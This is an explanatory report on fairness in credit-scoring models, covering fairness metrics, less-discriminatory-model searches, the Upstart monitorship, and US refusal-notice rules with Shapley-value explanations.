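| Would default | 1,040 | 320 |
| Would default and approved | 240 (23.1%) | 45 (14.1%) |

The equal-opportunity difference compares approval rates among people who would repay:

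equal-opportunity difference = P(approved | would repay, B) − P(approved | would repay, A)

The difference here is 50.9% − 65.5%, or about −15 percentage points, so a creditworthy person in group B is much more likely to be turned away than one in group A.

Calibration by group is about whether the estimates are right for each group. A model is calibrated if, for every estimate s and every group g,

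P(default | estimate s, group g) = s

This model is calibrated because people with an estimated default risk of 5% default 5% of the time in both groups. The model that Coots and colleagues rebuilt overestimated women's risk, so it was not calibrated.

The AUC measures how well the model ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers. It is the share of defaulter–repayer pairs in which the defaulter has the higher estimated risk, with ties counted as half. In group A, the defaulter is in the upper band and the repayer in the lower one in 50% of pairs, and both are in the same band in 42%, so the AUC is 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71. In group B it is 0.68.

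A lower AUC in one group means the model ranks people in that group less well, often because it has less data on them. But the AUC does not show whether the model is too harsh on a whole group. Adding 10 points to every estimate in group B would not change the order of people within that group, so its AUC would stay the same. Some lenders instead use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS), which has the same weakness. The KS is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers whom the model places above that cut-off. In group A the upper band contains 77% of the defaulters and 34% of the repayers, so the KS is about 0.42.

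### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Default rates are 13% in group A and 16% in group B, and when default rates differ, no imperfect model can be calibrated and also make errors at equal rates in both groups. The lender may therefore be unable to keep the model calibrated and also approve creditworthy people at the same rate in both groups.

To close the 15-point gap, the lender would have to approve about 246 more people from group B who would repay. They are all in the upper band, where the model's scores don't separate them from people who would default, so the lender would have to approve about 328 people from that band, 82 of whom would default. Approved borrowers would then default 10.3% of the time in group B and 5% in group A. If the lender did this by moving the 328 people into the lower band, a "5%" estimate would be right for group A and far too low for group B.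 The change would also raise the share of group B's defaulters who get loans from 14% to 40%. Group A's share is 23%, so the gap in this kind of error would widen from 9 points to 17.

The conflict isn't peculiar to a model with two bands. If a model is calibrated for a group, its average estimate equals the group's default rate, d. Let a be the average estimate for people who will default and b the average for people who will repay. Then

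d × a + (1 − d) × b = d

Equal errors means that a and b are the same in both groups. But if d differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when a = 1 and b = 0, meaning the model predicts every default perfectly.

US law limits the choice, because approving those 328 people because of their group would be disparate treatment. A lender can still use the equal-opportunity difference to see how many creditworthy people a model rejects, and then look for better inputs.

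### Accepting a model that is no worse than history

One lawyer told Black and colleagues about a different standard. The lawyer's institution compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers its fair lending risk low if the model does not widen the historical gap between groups.

This practice is defensible because it is close to a check of calibration by group and would catch a model that overestimates one group's risk. A lender can also fairly argue that it should not have to ignore real differences in repayment that it did not cause.

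The comparison has to be like with like, though. In the example, group B defaults 1.23 times as often as group A, but the calibrated model refuses group B 1.38 times as often, because a cut-off turns a modest difference in risk into a larger difference in decisions. The gap can be much wider in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* compared models trained on loans from the platform Lending Club. The lowest-income quarter of borrowers had defaulted 1.44 times as often as the highest-income quarter, but a logistic regression flagged the lowest-income quarter as likely defaulters 1.83 times as often, and a more complex model 2.78 times as often. A lender that compares only average predictions with past defaults could miss that increase.

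The historical rates may also reflect earlier discrimination. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* notes that lenders can discriminate by charging higher interest rates, setting lower credit limits or demanding more guarantees, as well as by refusing loans. A higher interest rate makes instalments larger, so the borrower is more likely to miss one. If lenders overcharged group B in the past, the extra defaults are in the data, and a model that reproduces them still passes the check.

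In a legal defence, the practice at best helps the lender show a business need at step two of the effects test. It does not rebut a challenger who produces another model with equal losses and a smaller gap at step three.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

Historical data also contains no repayment records for people the lender refused. In the example, the lender will eventually learn that 45 of its 900 borrowers in group B defaulted, but it will never learn how many of the 1,100 refused applicants would have, so it cannot calculate the true equal-opportunity difference. The table above assumed that 25% of them would have defaulted. If the true figure were 10%, 1,845 people in group B would have repaid instead of 1,680, and the lender would have approved only 46% of them. The equal-opportunity difference would then be about −19 points if group A's figures stayed the same.

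The same gap in the data can make a model's mistakes persist. If a model wrongly rates a type of applicant as risky, the lender refuses them, collects no evidence that the rating was wrong, and trains the next model on the people it approved.

A lender can estimate how refused applicants would have repaid in three ways. It can assume that they would behave like approved applicants with similar data, which is easy but assumes what it needs to prove. It can buy credit-bureau records showing how they handled loans from other lenders, although those loans had different terms and some people never got one. Or it can approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. For group B, a 5% share would be 55 people. About 14 defaults among them would support the 25% estimate, while five or six would suggest that the model is too harsh. This method gives the best evidence of the three,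 but the lender bears the losses from the defaults. Any file that reports an equal-opportunity difference should state the method used to fill in the missing outcomes.

### People, algorithms and language models

Mortgage data provide the best evidence on whether people or software treat groups more equally, because lenders have to record applicants' race. Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Software from government-related mortgage programmes evaluated each application without using race or neighbourhood, and an underwriter at the lender then decided whether to approve it. The researchers could therefore compare the software's recommendation with the underwriter's decision on the same application.

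If lenders had followed the software's recommendations, the gap in refusals between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. Most of that gap came from differences in credit scores, debts and down payments. After controlling for these factors and the software's recommendation, the researchers found that Black applicants were 2 points more likely to be refused than White applicants, Asian applicants 1.4 points and Hispanic applicants 1 point. A well-known study from the early 1990s had found a difference of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

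Even the remaining 2 points may not all be discrimination. The software also rejected Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White applicants who looked the same in the data. It was not given race, so it must have used something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. The unexplained gaps were largest at the strictest lenders and close to zero at the most lenient, which fits the same explanation. Bhutta and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 and again concluded that observable risk explains most of the disparity.

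The study looked for disparate treatment, so it took credit scores as given and did not test whether relying on them has an unjustified disparate impact. The researchers do suggest one possible source of such impact, which is that many lenders set stricter standards than the software. These standards may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the default risk.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to algorithms on approvals. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that from 2009 to 2015, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable others, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The underlying study, *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era* by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, also found that Black and Hispanic borrowers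 paid 7.9 basis points more on purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). This added up to $765 million a year in extra interest.

Bhutta and colleagues criticise the study's estimates of refusals for not controlling for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained difference in interest rates was only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. These figures are the better guide to mortgages today because the data are newer and more detailed. They are a much weaker guide to unsecured loans, where lenders have more freedom over pricing and there are no official records of race to check.

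Evidence from outside mortgages is thinner, and some of it is less comforting. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models that did not use sensitive traits on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group defined by ethnicity and social position, with an equal-opportunity difference of −16.5 points. A neural network had a better AUC, 0.792, but a worse ratio, 0.58. These results cover one lender and one broadly defined group, but they show why a team should measure disparities again whenever it changes the type of model, even if accuracy improves.

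Language models can be tested more directly, by giving them loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes such a test by a team at Lehigh University. The leading commercial models the team tested recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants.

Adverse impact ratio (AIR) thresholds such as 0.9 are unsuitable for tests that change only the applicant's race. Suppose a lender submits 1,000 applications to a model twice, once as White and once as Black. The model approves 600 of the White versions. When the race changes to Black, 60 of those approvals become refusals and 10 refusals become approvals, so the model approves 550 of the Black versions. The AIR is 550/600, or 0.92, which would pass. But only race differed between the versions, so this is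 disparate treatment. The 70 changed decisions give a z-score of about 6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Lenders normally remove race from an application, so a realistic test would change something that can reveal it, such as the applicant's name or university. A lender should also submit each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model. The models that the Lehigh team tested are now more than two years old, so their results are a reason to test a current model but don't replace that test.

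## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a wide gap in approvals between groups can look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), a model that predicts default about as well but has a smaller gap. Under the effects test, which still applies to home loans and in some states, a challenger can win a case by producing an LDA, so a lender has good reason to look for one first.

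### Why equally accurate models differ

Two models can be equally accurate but differ in whom their mistakes affect. For example, each may wrongly refuse 1,000 creditworthy people, but 300 of them may belong to the protected group under one model and 200 under the other.

Such differences are common because training involves arbitrary choices. For example, the software may learn from a random sample of past loans, processed in random order. If the length of a credit history and a record of on-time rent predict default about equally well, a slightly different sample can change which one the model relies on. Overall accuracy barely changes, but a model that relies on rent will approve more people who immigrated recently. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

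Lenders sometimes argue that a gap is unavoidable because groups default at different rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when that is true. They measure a model's usefulness as

U = share of repayers approved − λ × share of defaulters approved

where λ is the weight the lender puts on approving defaulters. If the comparison group repays more often, a set of approvals that is at least as useful and has no gap exists whenever U is no higher than

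U* = 1 − min(n_c / n_repay, λ × n_p / n_default) × (r_c − r_p)

n_c and n_p are the numbers of applicants in the comparison and protected groups, n_repay and n_default are the numbers who would repay and default, and r_c and r_p are the shares of each group who would repay. In the previous section's example, 87% of 8,000 comparison applicants and 84% of 2,000 protected applicants would repay, so U* is about 0.97 when λ = 1. The example's model approved 63% of repayers and 21% of defaulters, so its U is only 0.42.

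Different default rates therefore do not make that model's gap unavoidable. But the proof relies on choosing whom to approve based on outcomes, which a lender cannot know in advance, so it does not show that a usable model without a gap exists.

### Removing inputs and comparing candidates

Most of the practitioners Black and colleagues interviewed about their search methods relied mainly on drop-one analysis. For a model with 40 inputs, the team trains 40 new versions, each without a different input, and measures each version's accuracy and approval gap. The team needs demographic data only to measure the approval gap.

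Drop-one analysis suits small scorecards, though one engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. A machine-learning model can often reconstruct a removed input from the others, for example by using the age of the oldest credit card in place of the length of the credit history. The analysis also misses combinations of inputs, and 40 inputs can form about a trillion sets.

A more powerful search varies the inputs together with the model's settings, called hyperparameters, such as how many tests a decision tree can apply before it reaches an answer. Some firms train thousands of candidates this way and pick the one with the smallest gap between demographic groups among those that perform nearly as well as the original. They use demographic data to choose among finished models, and sometimes to decide which settings to try next. An engineer at one firm said its lawyers accepted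 this because the demographic data stayed at "arm's length" from the training.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple version of this search on US census data. They trained up to 100 models on random samples, chose the one with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and measured it on a third. On average, the gap on the third set shrank as they trained more models, with no loss of usefulness. But the chance that they had picked the best candidate also fell, so someone challenging a lender with later data may be able to show that it trained a better model and didn't choose it.

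### Building fairness into the training

Other methods use the group of each past borrower during training itself. Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose the training data contain 8,000 comparison borrowers, of whom 13% defaulted, and 2,000 protected borrowers, of whom 16% defaulted. Reweighting counts each default in the protected group as 0.85 of a loan and each repaid loan as 1.03. In the comparison group, the weights are 1.05 and 0.99. Both groups then have a weighted default rate of 13.6%, so the model is less likely to treat signs of group membership as predictors of risk. If the original difference in defaults reflected a real difference in risk, though, the new model may underestimate the protected group's risk.

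A fairness penalty changes what the training tries to minimise:

training objective = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Here λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary model. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each borrower's group from the first model's predictions. It trains the first model to predict default accurately while making the second model's predictions inaccurate.

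Both methods can find models that a search through ordinary candidates would miss. But US lenders usually have only estimates of race, and training on estimates builds their errors into the model.

Some researchers also adjust decisions after training, for example by setting a lower cut-off for one group. This requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made, so it is disparate treatment in US lending.

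### Whether debiasing is itself disparate treatment

Many US lenders avoid reweighing, penalties and adversarial debiasing because they think any use of race while building a model is disparate treatment. A vendor told Black and colleagues that regulators had not "fully signed off" on many of these methods. Some firms use them anyway, and one engineer found adversarial networks "way more impactful" than drop-one analysis.

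Lenders have reason to worry about reweighing. It makes a past loan count for more or less because of the borrower's race, and the lender does this to change racial outcomes, the kind of motive that caused trouble in *Ricci*. Defenders reply that the finished model does not use race, that it gives applicants with the same data the same score, and that the lender reweighs the loans before launch. Black and colleagues reject the view that the law bars all use of racial data in model development.

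Choosing among finished models is easier to defend than training with a fairness penalty. Suppose protected applicants use prepaid phones more often, but the type of phone plan does not predict repayment within either group. A penalty could lead the model to add points for a prepaid phone simply because this narrows the gap between groups. The phone plan would then be a proxy for group membership, and the CFPB's 2026 rule bars using a criterion with the intention of favouring one group. A reviewer can check for this by comparing each input's effect before and after debiasing and questioning any effect that has reversed or grown without a credit-related reason.

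Helping one group can also hurt another. An engineer described having to check a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups. In its search for alternatives to Upstart's model, Relman Colfax would not recommend one that created a significant new gap for another group or predicted another group's risk meaningfully less well.

### How much accuracy a lender will give up

Suppose a lender's baseline model has an AUC of 0.750 and an AIR of 0.75. Its search produces candidate B, with an AUC of 0.747 and an AIR of 0.82, and candidate C, with 0.735 and 0.86. The lender's tolerance for lost accuracy decides which model it uses:

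| Tolerance | Lowest acceptable AUC | Candidates that qualify | Model with the best AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0.750 | None | Baseline, 0.75 |
| One AUC point | 0.740 | B | B, 0.82 |
| Two AUC points | 0.730 | B and C | C, 0.86 |
| Baseline's confidence interval, ±0.006 | 0.744 | B | B, 0.82 |

An AUC point here is 0.01. Firms also express tolerances as percentages, and a 2% tolerance on an AUC of 0.750 is 0.015, which would put the floor at 0.735. Candidate C would only just qualify, so the lender should choose between points and percentages before it sees the candidates.

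*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes three recurring practices: allowing a loss of one to two points, accepting any model within the baseline's confidence interval, and accepting a model that outperforms an earlier version of the lender's system. Candidate C would qualify under the third if the lender's previous model had an AUC of 0.730.

Other firms are much stricter, and a former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies allowed no loss of performance at all. A vendor described modellers who rejected alternatives with a KS of 0.48 or 0.49 because the original had 0.50. Relman Colfax reported that some lenders reject an alternative only when the KS loss reaches about 5%, a threshold under which both of those models would be acceptable.

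A lender that tolerates no loss in performance will usually keep the baseline, because it chose the baseline for scoring best on that measure. The law doesn't set a numerical tolerance. Gillis and colleagues note that official descriptions of an acceptable alternative range from "equally effective" to one that can "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect". Courts have accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative costs, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024).

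### What the loss costs in money

An executive can judge dollars more easily than AUC points, but converting one to the other requires assumptions. Suppose 100,000 people, a fifth of them from the protected group, apply for $10,000 loans. Ten percent of the applicants would default, and the lender approves 57,000 people whichever model it uses. If the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines how far the curves overlap, and so how many defaulters get loans. Suppose also that each extra default costs the lender $7,000 in principal and lost interest.

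| | Baseline | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 2,466 | 2,505 | 2,660 |
| Extra cost | – | $273,000 | $1.36 million |
| Approved from the protected group | 9,000 | 9,700 | 10,090 |

If the lender earns an average of $300 per loan, its profit is $17.1 million. Candidate B would reduce that by 1.6% and candidate C by 7.9%. Each additional protected applicant approved costs about $390 when moving from the baseline to B, and about $2,800 when moving from B to C. On these figures, a lender could reasonably adopt B and reject C, but it would struggle to explain rejecting both.

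The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the extra borrowers repay more often than the baseline predicts, the true cost is lower. The lender can check whether they do only by lending to some of them.

### The complaint about drift

Models lose accuracy as customers and the economy change, which modellers call drift. A vendor asked why a lender that accepts a 2.5% or 5% loss from drift before retraining a model will not accept the same loss to reduce disparate impact. A lender with a 5% limit would let the example's baseline fall to an AUC of about 0.71, yet it might reject candidate C at 0.735.

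Firms that refuse any loss in predictive performance justify this by their interest in profit. They could add that every model drifts, so an alternative that starts with lower performance will also end with lower performance. Candidate C, for example, could fall to about 0.70 before the lender retrained it.

That reply is somewhat convincing against candidate C but very weak against B. A lender that ignores a loss of 0.037 for months cannot easily argue that a loss of 0.003 threatens its business. Relman Colfax made the same point about how a court might see it.

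### What experiments have found

Alcarva's study of a Southern European lender, described in the previous section, also tested ways of narrowing the gap. The AIR had been 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. Reweighing raised it to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing raised it to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765.

Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. How much accuracy the correction appears to lose depends on the model used for comparison. An AUC of 0.765 is 2.7 points below the uncorrected neural network, so it would fail a two-point tolerance, but it is 3.1 points above the plain logistic regression. A lender replacing an old scorecard could therefore get both a more accurate model and a smaller gap. The smaller loss from reweighing would still narrowly fail a one-point tolerance,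 and neither result reaches the 0.90 that many lenders use as a threshold.

Gillis and colleagues trained many models on each of three public datasets (incomes, German credit and Boston mortgages) and kept only the more accurate ones, between 250 and 464 per dataset. Some of the most accurate models came from the fairness techniques, probably because these led the researchers to try options they would otherwise have missed.

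Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a search method for lenders that lack the resources to train hundreds of candidate models. They suggest starting with a horizontal search, which compares types of model such as logistic regression and decision trees, before a vertical search, which adjusts a single type. The lender measures how much each type would expand lending and how much it would harm minority borrowers, plots the results, and openly weighs expanding lending against limiting harm. The researchers applied this method to 2021 US mortgage data.

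These mortgage data record whether lenders approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. A model that scores well on them is good at reproducing past lenders' decisions, so the framework is more useful as a procedure than as evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. Most of the team work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a plaintiff in the lawsuit over the CFPB's rule. They also report an earlier test of distribution matching, which trains a model to give groups similar spreads of scores. In that test, it reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20% without reducing accuracy.

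### Why nobody can prove that no better model exists

Sceptics object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping:

stop when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

Here c is the cost of training one more model and b is the value the firm puts on reducing the gap by one point. If a model costs $500 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction at $50,000, it should stop when the expected reduction from the next model falls below 0.01 points. The firm cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that is very likely to hold.

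The researchers retrained models repeatedly on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The objection that a search could go on endlessly is therefore weak for simple retraining. But this limit applies only to the training procedure the lender chose. If the lender never collects data on rent payments, retraining 1,000 models will not show what a model that used the data could do.

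Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This holds even for a lender that knows the exact chance of repayment for every type of applicant. They also showed that such a lender can efficiently get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap, so the difficulty of finding the perfect model does little to justify not finding a good one. The bigger obstacle for real lenders is that they don't know those chances of repayment.

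A challenger's model needs scrutiny too. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data and everyone in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap in approval rates between groups on the second, but it would be useless for the next applicant. They argue that a court should ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, and should be more suspicious of complicated models than simple ones. They also warn that a challenger who has seen the lender's actual applicants can use hindsight to pick a model that looked no better when the lender made its choice.

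Challengers have difficulty building an alternative model because the obvious methods require the lender's model or much of its training data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) studies how a claimant in an employment case, with little access to the existing model or its training data, could show that a better model exists.

### The Upstart monitorship

The best public record of a search for a less discriminatory version of a working credit model comes from Upstart, whose model uses information about borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using such data charged graduates of minority-serving colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax monitor the model.

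Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It adjusted these incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group had the same average income as other colleges. Because the adjustment depends on colleges' racial make-up, it could itself draw a disparate-treatment objection.

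In its 2022 report, Relman Colfax again found an AIR below 0.90 for Black applicants and searched for alternatives by varying inputs and settings. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own error measure, which covers both default and early repayment. Tests on five different parts of the data gave the baseline's average error a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor treated any model within 10 points as a reasonable substitute. Two candidates stood out:

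| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Added error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Borrowers accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have raised its direct income, while its partners would have borne the expected losses. These estimates assume that the baseline's predictions are exactly right, although the monitor found signs that the baseline overestimated defaults. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its system before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked it to apply the same standard to future models.

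Upstart refused, saying the standard would unacceptably compromise accuracy. It relies on outside investors, who are sensitive to errors in predicting risk. It also objected to the statistics, because it tests two models on the same data and measures the difference directly. Candidate B in the earlier example falls within the baseline's interval of ±0.006, but if it did slightly worse in each of 15 such tests, its loss of 0.003 would almost certainly be real.

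Relman Colfax replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter. In one test, an alternative did 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This test was imperfect because the monitor had used some later data to decide which inputs to remove.

Upstart had the better statistical argument. An uncertainty interval measures how precisely the lender has tested its model, so it shrinks with more testing. The monitor itself calculated that running 15 tests instead of five would have cut the interval to about 5 points, which Model 2 would barely have met. Expected profit is a better guide to whether a loss matters, and a 3.6% fall is not obviously trivial.

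The monitor's stronger argument was its finding that Model 2 predicted default as well as the baseline did. Model 2's extra error must therefore have come mainly from predicting early repayment. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending. If so, a lender may not be able to reject an alternative model for predicting early repayment less well, though Relman Colfax considers the scope of legitimate business interests unsettled.

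The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a significant gap puts the AIR below 0.90. It had also developed its own form of adversarial debiasing, which it said worked well, but the monitor did not verify this. To limit costs, Upstart planned to use this method on approval gaps only when the AIR fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search when it was between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart also planned to use its debiasing method when the model overestimated a protected group's defaults and the AIR was below 0.90.

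Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the two groups declined to endorse it. In its final report, Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart over the standard for alternatives. But it warned that even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing" if a lender's rules mean it rarely or never adopts an alternative.

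## Explaining a refusal and providing human review

Most people who are refused credit have a legal right to learn why. US law focuses on the reasons the lender gives, while European law also lets many applicants ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

### What a US refusal notice must contain

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a US lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must normally send a written adverse action notice. The notice identifies the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, sets out the ban on discrimination, and either lists the specific reasons for the refusal or explains how to get them. If the reasons aren't listed, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them.

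The lender must give its principal reasons for a refusal, and it cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant would not understand how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repayment. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If software passes an application and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

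The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. It also does not have to give reasons to an applicant who asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent credit inquiries are one of them). Those factors explain the score, which may not be why the lender refused, so they cannot replace the lender's own reasons.

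States enforce similar duties. Massachusetts alleged that the student lender Earnest sent refusal notices without accurate reasons because of limits in the design of its system, according to the National Law Review. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle that and other allegations (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025). From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than federal law by requiring banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions about customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026).

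### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB twice explained how the notice rules apply to complicated models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they may not use a model so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check how accurate those approximations are.

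The second circular, released in 2023 and published in the Federal Register (2024), dealt with the checklist of reasons on the Bureau's sample forms. The Bureau wrote that if a lender uses a model and refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

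The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, and lists them on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It said it was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. The Federal Register notice (2025) described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and contained no criticism of either circular's reasoning.

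Lenders' duties have changed very little as a result. NCLC (2025) pointed out that the statute, the regulation and its official comments all stayed in place. For instance, the ban on ticking the closest listed reason also appears in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The regulation does not explicitly warn about approximations, but the warning follows from the duty to describe the scored factors accurately. In practice, though, federal examiners are less likely to ask how a lender tested its explanations.

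### Getting reasons out of a machine-learning model

Traditional scorecards make reasons easy to find, because they award points for each factor. Under the official comments, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the factors with the biggest shortfalls. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is also acceptable.

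A machine-learning model does not assign separate points to each input, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Lenders commonly use Shapley values instead, which divide the difference between the applicant's estimated risk and a reference applicant's among the model's inputs. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of default, in percent, as

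risk = 5 + 2m + 0.2(d − 20) + 0.1m(d − 20) − 0.5h

where m is the number of missed payments, d is the share of income that goes on debts, in percent, and h is the length of the credit history in years. The fourth term makes debts count for more if the applicant has missed payments. Real models are far more complicated, but the lender can treat them the same way by running them repeatedly.

The applicant has missed two payments, spends 40% of income on debts and has a two-year credit history. The model estimates a 16% risk, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. The reference is a typical applicant with no missed payments, debts at 30% of income and a ten-year history, whose risk is 2%. The lender runs the model on every mixture of the two people:

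| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Missed payments | 8% |
| Debts | 4% |
| Credit history | 6% |
| Missed payments and debts | 12% |
| Missed payments and credit history | 12% |
| Debts and credit history | 8% |
| All three | 16% |

An input's Shapley value is the average change in the estimate when that input switches from the reference's value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch:

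φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, v is the model's estimate, and S is the set of inputs that switched before input i. The sum runs over all n! orders, which is six for three inputs. Missed payments add 6 points in the three orders where they switch before debts and 8 in the three where they switch after, so their value is the average, 7. Debts add 2 or 4 points, an average of 3, and credit history always adds 4. The three values sum to 14 points, the full gap between 2% and 16%.

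The lender then ranks the inputs and words them as reasons. If it gives two, the applicant will read something like "delinquent credit obligations" and "length of credit history". For a plain scorecard, an input's Shapley value is the applicant's shortfall in points on that input against the reference, so the calculation gives the same result as the official method.

When a model has dozens of inputs, there are too many mixtures to run them all, so general-purpose software runs a sample, and the ranking may vary between runs if two values are close. Faster exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. The lender also has to decide which inputs to combine. If a model has three late-payment inputs worth 2 points each, and credit history is worth 4, credit history will rank first unless the lender adds the late-payment inputs together.

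### How the comparison changes the reasons

Suppose the lender instead uses the other group the official comments allow, people who only just passed. A typical one has missed two payments, spends 25% of income on debts and has a three-year history, which gives an estimated risk of 9.5%.

| Points added to the refused applicant's risk | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people who just passed |
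|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 7 | 0 |
| Debts | 3 | 6 |
| Credit history | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 14 | 6.5 |

Debts were the least important factor in the first comparison but are almost the only one in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. The official comments allow both comparisons.

The second comparison is usually more helpful to someone who wants to reapply. Cutting debts to 24% of income would lower this applicant's risk to 9.6%, enough to pass, but a ten-year credit history would still leave it at 12%. However, this comparison leaves out missed payments, and without them the risk would have been 8%. Under the comments, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, so a careful lender would test its list by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model. By that test, both missed payments and debts belong in the notice.

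A lender could also pick whichever reference produces the least embarrassing reasons, so the validator should ask who chose it, when, and whether the lender has changed it since launch.

### How far to trust the explanations

Researchers have found that explanation tools often work but can disagree. In *Machine Learning Explainability and Fairness*, the non-profit research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested commercial and open-source tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the inputs that drove refusals, even in complex models, but no tool was best at everything, and results depended on how people used them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often ranked inputs differently for the same prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way of deciding which ranking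 to believe.

Defaults are usually rare, which also makes credit decisions harder to explain reliably. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets*, made defaults progressively rarer in mortgage data and found that explanations became less stable. The reasons a lender gives for refusals are therefore likely to be less stable for prime mortgages than for subprime credit cards.

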